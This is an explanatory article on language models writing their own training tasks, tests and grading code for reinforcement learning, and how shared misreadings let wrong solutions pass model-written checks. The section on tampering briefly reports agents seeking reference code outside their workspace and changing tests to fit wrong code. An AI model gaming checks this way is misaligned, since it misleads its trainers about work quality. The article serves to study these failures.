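# Model-written training tasks, tests and graders, and the risk that a model certifies its own mistakes

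## Why models write their own training tasks, and what can go wrong

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes several attempts at a task, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use RL to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, better at mathematics, programming and office work. Most of the early tasks came from people. In a growing number of methods, a language model writes the tasks instead, including the problem, the tests that check the answer, the simulated website where the work takes place, and sometimes the program that awards the score.

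Having models write their own training tasks saves labour and lets the supply of tasks grow with the model. But the model that writes the check for a task may share a misunderstanding with the model in training. Training then rewards wrong work and makes it more common.

### From a task to an update

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They give a typical example of a training task, in which a model is told to fix a bug in a code repository. The model can read and edit files and run commands. When it finishes, a grader runs the repository's tests, and the attempt succeeds if they pass.

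In such a set-up, the policy is the model being trained, and the verifier is whatever scores its attempts. Here the verifier is a set of unit tests, but elsewhere it may be a grading script, a second model acting as judge, or a proof checker, which is software that confirms each step of a formal mathematical proof. A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a given input and compares the result with an expected output, which the test treats as correct.

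The policy attempts the same task many times because a common type of update rule learns from the differences between attempts. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Li, Jin and colleagues describe in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), each attempt receives an "advantage". Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

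Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and the verifier gives two a score of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. The update makes the accepted attempts more probable and the rejected ones less probable. If the verifier accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task.

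For this reason, developers watch the solve rate, the fraction of attempts that the verifier accepts. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum of around 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At around 70 percent, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

The formula depends only on the score, not on whether the attempt was right. A false acceptance (a wrong attempt that the verifier scores as correct) therefore changes the model as much as a true acceptance does.

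### Why reliable checks are scarce

Automatic scoring works only when a program can check the answer. According to *Golden Goose* (2026), this requirement limits training data to tasks such as mathematics problems whose answers software can parse and coding problems with runnable tests, and dataset builders typically discard tasks with long or open-ended answers, such as medical diagnosis. Mathematics and coding came first for the same reason, and OpenAI trained o1, the model that began the current wave of RL, on both.

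For other tasks, people have to build a way to check the model's work. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a newsletter article on the trade in training data, gives the example of a vendor who wants to teach a model to make slides. The vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires consultants and designers to write a grading rubric. For coding tasks, vendors buy companies' private repositories, because a codebase's history contains real bugs and the engineers' fixes for them.

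Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a single task at roughly $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product like Slack. Laboratories need many tasks. Prime Intellect's catalogue has 23 collections with about 365,000 tasks in all. Commissioning that many at the interviewees' prices would cost between $73 million and $730 million, though the catalogue's tasks may not match commissioned ones in quality. Several interviewees thought quality control was a harder constraint than finding experts. One researcher wondered how a laboratory could be sure that its contractors were not just using language models, so some tasks that laboratories buy as human work may already be model-written.

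Any fixed collection of tasks also gets easier as the model improves, and the policy has little left to learn from a problem it already solves seven times in ten. Li and colleagues treat this mismatch between the tasks' difficulty and the model's ability as a main reason to replace static datasets with environments that adjust to the learner. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubt that expert curation can keep pace with reasoning models. They argue that if AI systems come to exceed human intelligence, those systems may learn little from tasks that humans design.

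A model, by contrast, writes tasks quickly and for almost nothing. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, asked a small model for 3,000 short programming tasks and got between 2,178 and 2,705 usable ones in the first round. Writing them, attempting them and training on the results took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. The tasks, which asked what a program prints, were far simpler than a replica of Slack, but the difference in cost is large enough to explain the interest in model-written tasks.

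### Four things a model can write

A training task has four parts, and a model can write any of them:

- the task, which states what to do;
- the reference solution, which the trainers assume to be correct and use to produce or check expected outputs;
- the tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs;
- the grading code, which runs the tests or inspects the final state of a simulated website and turns the result into a score.

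Zhao and colleagues use three types of task. In one, a model writes a program and an input, the Python interpreter runs the program, and the same model then tries to predict the output, which is a form of self-play. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a model writes tasks for an imitation website, each with a validation program. That program first simulates the task to confirm that it is possible, then supplies the conditions a judge uses to score later attempts. Chauhan and colleagues had a model write a one-sentence specification and a program to implement it, and in one version of their experiment they took the program's output as the correct answer.

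| Set-up | Task | Reference solution | Expected outputs | Grading code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix from an existing codebase | A real bug | The engineers' fix | The codebase's own tests | Script that runs the tests |
| Slide-making with a rubric | Data vendor | Sample decks, if any | Experts' rubric in place of exact outputs | A judge, often a model, that applies the rubric |
| Program prediction, by Zhao and colleagues | Model | None needed: the program is part of the question | Python, running the program | Fixed comparison in Python |
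| Written specification, by Chauhan and colleagues | Model | Same model | Python, running the model's solution | Fixed comparison |
| Imitation website, in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* | Model | Model's validation program | Conditions that the same program returns | Judge built from those conditions |

Zhao and Chauhan both get expected outputs by running Python, but this establishes the correct answer only for Zhao. Zhao and colleagues ask what a given program prints, so running it provides ground truth, a correct answer determined by something other than the models in the training loop. Chauhan and colleagues ask what the answer to an English sentence should be, and running the model's own program shows only how the model understood the sentence. Researchers often describe both arrangements as grounded, meaning that tasks or scores depend on a source outside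 the model, such as program execution, an existing codebase, documents or human labels. In Chauhan's case, though, the outside source doesn't determine what the sentence means.

### A wrong answer that passes every check

Suppose a training task asks for the number of days between two dates, counting both the first and the last. A model writes the reference solution and the tests, but misreads the task as leaving out the last day. The mistake is easy to make because subtracting one date from another in Python gives that number. The solution subtracts the dates, so its answers are one day short. The expected outputs in the tests are also one day short because they come from the same misreading.

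| Dates | Days the task asks for | Solution returns | Test expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March to 6 March | 5 | 4 | 4 | Pass |
| 30 March to 2 April | 4 | 3 | 3 | Pass |
| 1 May to 1 May | 1 | 0 | 0 | Pass |

The solution passes every test, but all its answers are wrong. The tests include a month boundary and the single-day case that a careful programmer would add. The model wrote both the solution and the tests from the same misreading of the task, so comparing them will never turn up a discrepancy, however many more tests it writes from that reading.

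Suppose a policy attempts this task eight times. Six attempts only subtract the dates, and two correctly add the missing day. The verifier accepts the six wrong answers and rejects the two correct ones. Under the group-relative rule, each wrong attempt gets an advantage of about +0.6 and each correct attempt about −1.7, so the update pushes the model away from the right answer.

Self-certification occurs when a model earns reward from checks that it, its predecessor or a similar model wrote, and those checks accept shared errors as correct. Shared errors are mistakes that both the policy and the verifier make, and they are far more likely when the mistakes have a common origin.

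In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had AI agents write code for finite element analysis, a numerical method that engineers use to compute how structures deform under load. On one task, much as in the dates example, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, misinterpreted a material parameter and used that misinterpretation in both its code and its expected test results. The code passed the model's own tests but failed four of the five independent checks. The study did not involve training, but a training loop that rewarded Kimi K3 for passing its own tests would have rewarded that run.

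Chauhan and colleagues deliberately created such an error by fine-tuning a small model until it read "at most n" as "less than n". They then had the model write specifications and programs. On all 1,302 tasks of this type that they audited, running the model's program gave an answer that contained the misreading. They call the result close to a manipulation check, because the fine-tuning had included programs with the same error. The experiment confirms that running code does not protect against a misreading already in it, but it does not show how often ordinary models misread their tasks.

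### Consistency and correctness

The solution and tests in the dates example are consistent with each other but incorrect, because they disagree with what the task asked for. Running the code can show that they are consistent, but judging correctness requires a source outside the solution and tests, and the answer is sometimes unsettled even then. If the task had said only "the number of days between two dates", reasonable people would disagree about whether to count the last day, and the person who wanted the number would have to decide. Chauhan and colleagues had the same problem on a small scale. They treated "at most n" as including n by convention, and did not check with human readers that their specifications were unambiguous.

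Consistency is still some evidence of correctness. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) presents ConVerTest, a method that generates code and tests independently and discards tests on which the two disagree. In a sample of 100 invalid model-written tests, 28 percent required behaviour that the specification never requested, and a separately written solution will often expose such a test. The method uses agreement in place of ground truth, which fails when the solution and the test misread the specification in the same way. This may well happen if the same model makes a second attempt at the dates task.

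*Coding Triangle* (2025) had models solve programming problems and write tests for them. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions' pass rate exceeded their pass rate on the true tests by up to 40 percent. When the model wrote only the inputs and known-correct solutions supplied the outputs, the excess was at most 5 percent. These are maxima and may not come from the same model, but they suggest that letting a model decide the expected outputs is much riskier than letting it choose what to test. One model failed a problem entirely, but its solution was "Accepted" on its own tests. Models' solutions did fail some of the tests they wrote themselves, so the tests caught some real mistakes.

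Biased tests can favor a wrong attempt over a correct one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, inserted a misleading sentence into the descriptions of coding problems, sampled 64 candidate programs for each problem, and used model-written tests to choose among them. They counted how often the tests picked a wrong program when a correct one was available. The misleading sentence raised that rate in all eleven pairings of model and problem set, in one case from 4.7 to 12 percent of problems. The study involved selection among finished programs, not training, but a training loop uses the same kind of evidence to decide which attempts to reward.

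### How this differs from tampering with a grader

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The usual examples are exploits. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might search online for the solution, or look at later versions of a repository that already contain the fix. In preliminary runs by Hamdi and colleagues, agents tried to find the reference code outside their workspace, so the researchers blocked access to those files from the workspace.

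Isolating the workspace would not have helped with Kimi K3's material parameter, because a model can certify its own mistakes without using an exploit or intending to deceive. The policy does the task according to one interpretation, the verifier checks the work against the same interpretation, and someone watching for suspicious commands sees ordinary programming.

Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 agent submissions that had failed independent evaluation. In 28.5 percent of them, the tests shared an error or an unvalidated assumption with the code. In 12.0 percent, the agent changed a test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit code that was wrong, which is closer to tampering. Language models assigned these labels, and the three initial judges disagreed on more than half of the cases before a fourth model settled them. The sample excludes every successful run, and the shared errors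 found in it amount to about 8 percent of all 926 submissions.

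## Model-written tests and where the expected answers come from

In the dates example, a wrong solution passed the tests because the same misreading produced both the solution and the expected outputs. Anyone generating tests with a model for hundreds of thousands of programming problems has to decide where the expected outputs will come from. Choosing an input is fairly easy, but giving the correct output requires solving the problem, at least for that input. Dataset builders have taken outputs from a model's direct guess, a model-written program, a vote among many such programs, or an existing human solution.

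### Generating the inputs

A test input only has to obey the limits in the problem statement, and a short program can check that. In *rStar-Coder* (2025), researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and two Chinese universities had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write two functions for each competitive-programming problem, one to produce an input of a requested size and one to check it against the problem's limits. They ran the first function at sizes from 1 to 100,000 and kept the inputs that the second accepted. When they asked GPT-4o for inputs directly, the sizes never went above 1,000.

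*DuET* (2026), a paper on predicting test outputs, puts the other half of the job in a formula. Let d be the problem description and i the input. If correct code for the problem exists, the expected output is whatever that code returns on i. If not, a common method computes

expected output = e(g(d), i),

where g is a model that writes a program from the description and e runs that program on the input. Running the program adds no errors of its own, so the expected output is right whenever g(d) handles that input correctly.

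### Asking the model for the answer

The cheapest method is to ask a model for both the input and the expected output, without running a program. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started this way when they built the dataset of about 87,000 coding questions described in *ACECODER*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, questions from existing collections and asked it to rewrite each one in a standard format and "imagine" around 20 tests for it. They report that the imagined tests contained severe hallucinations.

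*rStar-Coder* compared the outputs GPT-4o predicted for 64 hard, expert-written problems with the outputs of known solutions. GPT-4o was right 12.7 percent of the time. A competition problem may require hundreds of steps for a single input, and the model has to work through all of them without running code.

Guesses are more accurate on easy problems. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025), Alves, Rocha and colleagues asked three models for test suites on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, once from each problem's description and once from its code. The roughly 980 suites produced 151 errors when run. About 64 percent were failed assertions, which generally means that the program returned something other than the output the test expected. Errors per suite can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 12.7 percent accuracy, but the gap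 suggests that guessing directly is acceptable only when the problem is simple enough to do in one's head.

### Checking the guesses against one program

Zeng and colleagues filtered their imagined tests using a stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which wrote one program for each question. They deleted every test that this program failed, then dropped questions with fewer than five tests left. This left 87,149 of the 124,006 questions. The average number of tests per question fell from about 18 to about 16, so roughly 1.4 million of the original 2.3 million tests remained.

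This filter keeps a test when GPT-4o-mini's guess matches the Qwen program's output. Where the Qwen program is wrong, the filter deletes correct tests and keeps only incorrect ones that match its error. Zeng and colleagues say filtering helps because the remaining tests "point to the same implicit program", which is a claim about consistency.

Their evidence for the tests' quality is indirect. They trained reward models, which score programs without running them, on data from the filtered tests and from the unfiltered ones, and used each to pick the best of 16 programs. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote the programs, filtering raised the average benchmark score from 45.2 to 47.7. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average rose from 56.6 to 57.6, but the score on HumanEval Plus, a version of HumanEval with more tests, fell by 3 points. In a separate experiment, they used the tests directly as the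 reward in RL, and the score of a Qwen model that had not yet had any instruction training rose from 44.4 to 52.3. The benchmarks have their own tests, so these gains are real. They imply that the model-written tests' expected outputs were right often enough to be useful, but they don't show the error rate.

In *KodCode* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote both a solution and a set of tests for each question. Xu and colleagues kept the pair only if the solution passed every test and the tests exercised every branch of the code. If a pair failed, GPT-4o wrote both again from scratch, up to ten times, because no correct solution could pass a wrong test. This produced about 279,000 questions with solutions and tests, which Xu and colleagues increased to 447,000 by having a model rewrite some questions in a second format.

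Xu and colleagues checked the results against human-written tests. They ran their procedure on 90 problems from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, and 381 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of newer and harder contest problems.

| Benchmark | Problems tried | Solutions that passed GPT-4o's own tests | Of these, right on the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 90 | 80 | 78 |
| LiveCodeBench | 381 | 190 | 189 |

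For the MBPP figure, the researchers manually reviewed failed solutions and excused some that had failed because of input formats or numerical precision. Even so, three wrong solutions in 270 is a very good result for a method with no outside source of answers, and it's the best evidence for letting a model check itself. If a solution is right, the tests it passes are right too.

However, people wrote and tested the benchmark problems, whereas the questions in the dataset are mostly model-written and therefore more likely to be vague or contradict themselves. The procedure also discarded half of the LiveCodeBench problems, presumably the harder half, so its accuracy on the rest is weak evidence of its accuracy on problems the model struggles with.

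Retries matter here. Suppose that on some hard question GPT-4o writes a correct solution with matching tests in 2 percent of attempts, a wrong solution with matching wrong tests in 1 percent, and a pair that disagrees in the remaining 97 percent. One attempt gets the question into the dataset 3 percent of the time, and ten attempts get it in 26 percent of the time. A third of these entries are wrong in either case, but ten attempts admit far more of them. (These rates are invented. Xu and colleagues introduced retries for a good reason, which was to stop the dataset from filling up with easy questions.)

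The released version of the dataset records how often GPT-4o's attempts passed. According to *SecPI* (2026), a paper on secure code that reuses the data, each question has a pass percentage between 0.1 and 1.0. A question at 0.1 had one agreeing pair in ten attempts. The question may be difficult, or the pair may have agreed only because their errors happened to match, and the pass percentage alone isn't enough to tell which.

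### Letting many programs vote

Instead of trusting one program, a builder can sample many and look for agreement. The standard early version is CodeT, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *CodeT* as a way to choose the best of many programs that a model has written for a problem. The model writes a batch of programs and a batch of tests, and every program runs on every test. CodeT then groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group:

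score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass.

It returns a program from the group with the highest score. Chen and colleagues call this dual execution agreement, because a group's score rises with both the number of tests its programs pass and the number of programs it contains.

In the dates task, for example, the right answer counts both the first and the last day. Suppose a model writes seven programs and five tests. Three tests expect the right number of days, and two follow the misreading that leaves out the last day. The seven programs behave in three different ways.

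| What the program does | 2 to 6 March, expects 5 | 30 March to 2 April, expects 4 | 1 May to 1 May, expects 1 | 2 to 6 March, expects 4 | 30 March to 2 April, expects 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both days (correct) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Subtracts the dates | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Counts both days, but gives every month 30 days | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |

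The winner depends on how many of the seven programs fall into each group. Here are two possible samples, with the tests unchanged.

| Group | First sample: programs | First sample: score | Second sample: programs | Second sample: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both days (correct) | 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Subtracts the dates | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| 30-day months | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

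In the first sample, CodeT picks a correct program even though two of the five tests are wrong. In the second, it picks a program that subtracts the dates. Three of the five tests are still correct, but the wrong group is large enough to outweigh them. A builder who saved the winning group's tests for a dataset would keep the two incorrect tests and discard the three correct ones. *Consistency Meets Verification* does filter tests, using an adapted form of dual execution agreement.

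Chen and colleagues state two assumptions behind the method: the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and two incorrect programs rarely pass the same tests by chance. The second sample violates the assumption about incorrect programs, because four of its separately drawn programs contain the same mistake. The method handles errors like the 30-day-month program well, since nothing else agrees with that program.

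With the strongest model that Chen and colleagues tested, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by a single chosen program from 47.0 to 65.8 percent. They also found that with a weaker model, code-cushman-001, CodeT ranked the wrong group of programs first on 53 of the 164 problems even though the model had written a correct program. The model had written at least one correct program for about 127 problems, so choosing by agreement failed in roughly two out of five of the cases where it could have succeeded.

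One of these failures closely resembles the dates example. The problem asked for a list sorted in an order that depended on the "sum( first index value, last index value)". Three programs added the first and last values, as intended, but four added up the whole list, and the method selected that group. Chen and colleagues attributed about 20 percent of the 53 failures to ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

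Chen and colleagues also call a test "toxic" if some generated program passes it but the known correct solution fails it. Stronger models wrote toxic tests less often. When Chen and colleagues ran weaker models' programs on the strongest model's tests instead of the weaker models' own, the share of HumanEval and MBPP problems solved rose by between 1.8 and 15.9 percentage points. CodeT and the models it ran on are now old, but researchers still compare against it, as in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026).

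### Mutual verification in rStar-Coder

*rStar-Coder* uses voting to label a training set rather than to choose programs. GPT-4o writes functions that generate the test inputs but not the expected outputs. For each model-written problem, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, writes 16 programs, and each runs on the same set of at least 50 inputs. If enough programs return identical outputs on the whole set, those outputs become the expected outputs and the agreeing programs count as correct. The researchers call this mutual verification.

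"Enough" normally means 60 percent, or ten of the 16 programs. For new problems that GPT-4o based on difficult ones from the contest site Codeforces, the researchers lowered the threshold to 40 percent to avoid losing hard problems. Seven programs are then enough, so two groups of seven could each agree on a different answer and both meet the threshold.

On the dates task, mutual verification would run the seven programs on the three date ranges and compare their answers. In both samples, the largest group of programs that agree has four of the seven, or 57 percent. A 60 percent threshold would reject both samples, while a 40 percent threshold would accept both and store the correct outputs 5, 4 and 1 from the first and the incorrect outputs 4, 3 and 0 from the second. No threshold on group size could separate the samples, because the largest group is the same size in both.

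A vote is much more likely to go wrong when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose each of 16 programs is right with some fixed probability, and every wrong program makes the same mistake. If the model is right 80 percent of the time, at least ten programs agree on the right answer in about 97 percent of votes, and at least ten almost never agree on the wrong one. If the model is right 40 percent of the time, at least ten programs agree on the wrong answer in about 53 percent of votes and on the right one in about 6 percent. Sampling more programs would make the wrong result more certain, because a larger vote more accurately reflects what the model usually does.

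Real errors are more scattered than this. Mutual verification relies on wrong programs tending to fail in different ways, especially over 50 inputs of varied size, and the measured accuracy supports it. On the 64 expert-written problems where GPT-4o's guesses were right 12.7 percent of the time, voting produced the right output for 96.8 percent of 3,150 inputs. Those outputs were checked against answers from the problems' known solutions, so the check is independent of both models.

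That figure counts inputs, not problems, and each problem had about 49 inputs. The roughly 100 wrong outputs could be in just two or three problems, or many problems could have one each. The difference matters for RL because a common rule, which Xu and colleagues use, rewards a program only if it passes every test, so one wrong expected output makes a correct program fail.

The 64 problems were also expert-written, whereas the vote is meant to label model-written problems, some of which the researchers acknowledge may be unsolvable. Of 1,565,632 model-written problems, 380,560 (24 percent) survived the vote. The rate ranged from about 7 percent for problems modelled on LeetCode and the International Olympiad in Informatics to about 34 percent for those modelled on the USA Computing Olympiad. A rejected problem may be broken or merely too hard for QwQ-32B, and the vote does not show which.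 *CodeScaler* (2026), a paper on reward models for code, describes this pipeline as more robust than Xu and colleagues' but similarly objects that challenging tests often fail mutual verification and are discarded.

On the Gold-level problems of the 2025 USA Computing Olympiad, QwQ-32B's programs were right about 6 percent of the time, or one in 16. If ten of its 16 programs agree on a problem that hard, then probably either the problem is easier than it looks or the programs share a mistake. Rejecting most such problems is therefore the safe outcome, and lowering the threshold for hard problems relaxes the check where the model is weakest.

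The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on each part of the data separately and on both together. It scored 46.8 percent on LiveCodeBench with the model-written problems, 49.7 percent with the expert-written ones, and 57.3 percent with both. There were ten times as many model-written problems, but the expert-written ones came with several solutions each, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wrong outputs. The higher combined score does show that the vote-labelled data added something the expert-written data lacked.

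### Running a human solution

*rStar-Coder* collected 57,215 expert-written problems from contests and public datasets, then removed duplicates and problems without a reference solution, which left 37,754. These problems didn't need a vote on the expected answers, because each reference solution could be run on the new inputs and its output recorded. A model still chose what to test, but the answers came from the reference solutions, which was the safer arrangement in *Coding Triangle* as well. HardTests and CodeContests+, two datasets from 2025, also take their outputs from existing solutions to contest problems.

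The drawback of human solutions is that they exist only for problems somebody has already solved, and they can no longer serve as references once a model changes the problem. Zeng and colleagues started from questions that came with programs, but left those programs out of the final dataset after GPT-4o-mini rewrote the questions.

| Dataset | Source of expected outputs | Problems kept | Independent check of the outputs |
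|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini's guesses, filtered by one Qwen2.5-Coder-32B program | 87,149 of 124,006 | Indirect: benchmark scores after training |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o, filtered by its own solution | About 279,000, then 447,000 after rewriting | 267 of 270 kept solutions right on human-written problems |
| *rStar-Coder*, model-written problems | Vote among 16 QwQ-32B programs | 380,560 of 1,565,632 | 96.8 percent of 3,150 outputs right on expert-written problems |
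| *rStar-Coder*, expert-written problems | Existing reference solutions | 37,754 of 57,215 | None: the researchers assumed the reference solutions correct |

Both direct measurements in the table used human-written problems, because those have answers to compare against. Measuring accuracy on the model-written problems would require programmers to solve a random sample by hand. Automatic quality scores don't measure this accuracy. *Combinatorial Synthesis* (2026), a more recent method for writing coding problems, has a judging model rate the tests for diversity and coverage of edge cases, but a test can score well on both and still have the wrong expected output.

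Later users of a dataset can lose track of where its answers came from. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, trained models on 9,688 of the hard questions from Xu and colleagues' dataset, in which GPT-4o wrote both the solutions and the tests. When a newly written test had the wrong output, they replaced that output with the return value of what they call the ground-truth solution. They also compared their method with training on what they call "human-annotated tests".

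## Why a model's code and its tests can be wrong together

Xu and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o's solution passed GPT-4o's tests, which works as long as the two rarely contain the same mistake. But if the model writes the tests with its faulty code in view, it may take the expected outputs from what the code does and copy the error into the tests. The same model may also misread the task the same way both times, even if it writes the code and the tests separately.

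Sion and April (2026) draw the same distinction in *Who Verifies the Builder?*. A second agent writing the tests avoids inheriting the first agent's mistakes only if it doesn't read that agent's code, explanations or tests. Even then, a second copy of the same model may repeat the misreading because it had the same training data. Hiding the first agent's work is easy, but avoiding a repeated misreading requires a different model or an outside source.

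### Showing a model its own faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the harm done when tests inherit mistakes from the code. They used HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that rely on real software libraries. Five models each wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers kept solutions that ran without crashing but returned a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's tests, and dropped any that failed more than half. For each model and task, they used at most one of the remaining solutions, the one that failed the fewest tests and was therefore hard to catch.

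The model then wrote tests from the description alone, from the code alone, or from both. It could repair tests that didn't compile, but it couldn't change an expected output after seeing the test fail. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty solution and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for tests written after the code. To get tests of the second kind, the researchers placed the faulty solution in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply and then asked for tests, as a programmer using a chatbot might. They also tried three prompting methods meant to make a model more careful. The model either summarised the code in words first, reasoned step by step before writing the tests (chain-of-thought), or drafted the tests and then answered questions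 that check them (chain-of-verification). The table shows how many percentage points each approach fell below the description alone.

| Model | Description and code | Summary first | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
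| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Simple mean | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

(The averages that Konstantinou and colleagues state for chain-of-thought and for the single conversation are 13.4 and 11.7, each a point below the mean of their own per-model figures.)

The gaps are all statistically significant, and none of the prompting methods closes them. Giving the model the description as well as the code raised fault detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone, and that difference was not significant for any model. The MBPP experiments also used descriptions weakened in three ways, for instance by making the wording vague. Tests written from these descriptions still beat tests written from the description and the code, by 10.6 to 14.0 points on average.

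Writing more tests didn't help either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, was above 94 percent in nearly every condition, so coverage alone would not have revealed the difference. *KodCode*'s branch requirement wouldn't have revealed it either. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only weak correlations between coverage and bug detection when models wrote the tests from buggy code.

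The tests written from the description often included fewer inputs that made the faulty program go wrong. But they caught more faults, presumably because their expected outputs were right more often.

### What choosing hard faults does to the figures

A typical wrong solution is much easier to catch than these hard faults. Suppose a suite has five tests, and a fault changes the output on 5 percent of inputs. If every expected output is right, the suite catches the fault 23 percent of the time. If the test writer sees the code and, as a result, half of the expected outputs for the affected inputs repeat the fault's wrong output, detection falls to 12 percent. For a fault that changes 90 percent of outputs, the same amount of copying lowers detection only from about 100 percent to 95. These rates are invented, but they show that choosing hard faults lowers detection both with and without copying,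 and makes the proportional gap between the two larger.

The illustration assumes that copying affects each test separately. A misreading of the whole task, as in the dates example, makes all the tests wrong together, so even a fault that changes every output passes them. Konstantinou and colleagues filtered out such faults. A solution that is one day short on every input fails every reference test, so they would have discarded it as too easy. Their experiment therefore leaves out the errors for which showing the code may do the most harm.

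Some of the code counted as faulty may be correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a BigCodeBench task that asks for a series as long as the number of days in a range, with both dates "inclusive". For 1 to 10 January, two models debating the answer both wrote code that returned ten days, but the benchmark's test expects nine. An experiment that relies on the benchmark counts that code as faulty. It also doesn't count a test that expects ten days as detecting a fault, because that test fails on the reference solution. Keeping the solution that fails the fewest tests probably makes such cases more common, which would lower the detection rate in every condition.

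Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, picked faulty solutions at random. On HumanEval, tests from 11 older models caught 75.0 percent of the faults when the prompt contained the description and the faulty code, and 87.4 percent when it contained the description and correct code. On 41 real bugs from GitHub projects, with no description in the prompt, tests caught 7.1 percent when the prompt contained the faulty code and 13.5 percent when it contained correct code. Tests inherited mistakes from the faulty code in both settings, but this reduced detection proportionally more on the GitHub bugs, which were harder to find.

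Their data also show that a developer loses little by hiding the code. Across three benchmarks, 72 percent of tests written from the description alone had the right expected output. Adding correct code raised that only to 74 percent, and adding faulty code lowered it to 47. Alves and colleagues, who used only correct code, got mixed results. GPT-4o's tests had fewer errors when written from the description, while Amazon Q's had fewer when written from the code. Since the developer of a training pipeline can't know in advance which solutions are correct, hiding them looks like the better default.

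Huang and colleagues found, more reassuringly, that models were less easily misled by their own code than by code from elsewhere. The 2026 experiment didn't make that comparison, but its large gaps suggest that a model's own code can still mislead it substantially.

### Actual and intended behaviour

Putting the code in the prompt is nevertheless normal practice. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) surveyed 20 methods in which a model writes a test's assertions, and 75 percent of them put the program under test in the prompt. This makes sense for regression testing, which checks whether a later change alters the program's current behavior. Older tools such as EvoSuite record the program's current output as the expected output, so they can't find existing logic errors.

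In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed four language models a test with a correct assertion, beside either the original code or a copy with an inserted bug, and asked whether the assertion was correct. All four models accepted these assertions less often beside the buggy code, by 6 to 16 percentage points, under each of three prompts. DeepSeek V3, for example, accepted 55 percent beside the correct code and 39 percent beside the buggy code.

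Three of the models, though, rejected many correct assertions even when the code beside them was correct, so the models weren't judging assertions only by whether they matched the code. They also relied on clues to what the programmer meant. When the researchers replaced descriptive test and variable names with labels such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

A larger experiment shows where detection fails. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 233,300 programs from the same five models as the 2026 experiment above, half of them written from deliberately defective descriptions. Of the 233,300 programs, 73,785 were faulty. The researchers excluded 43,272 of these as trivial because at least a quarter of the available tests exposed them, then kept the hardest fault per task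 for each model, 6,066 in all. They counted a fault as triggered if a test input made the faulty program's output differ from the reference solution's, and as detected if the assertion also flagged it.

| Benchmark | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 31.6% | 3.2% |
| MBPP | 37.6% | 2.7% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.3% | 4.3% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 53.2% | 8.0% |

The models often chose an input that exposed the fault but then wrote the wrong answer for it. *Coding Triangle* found the same weakness.

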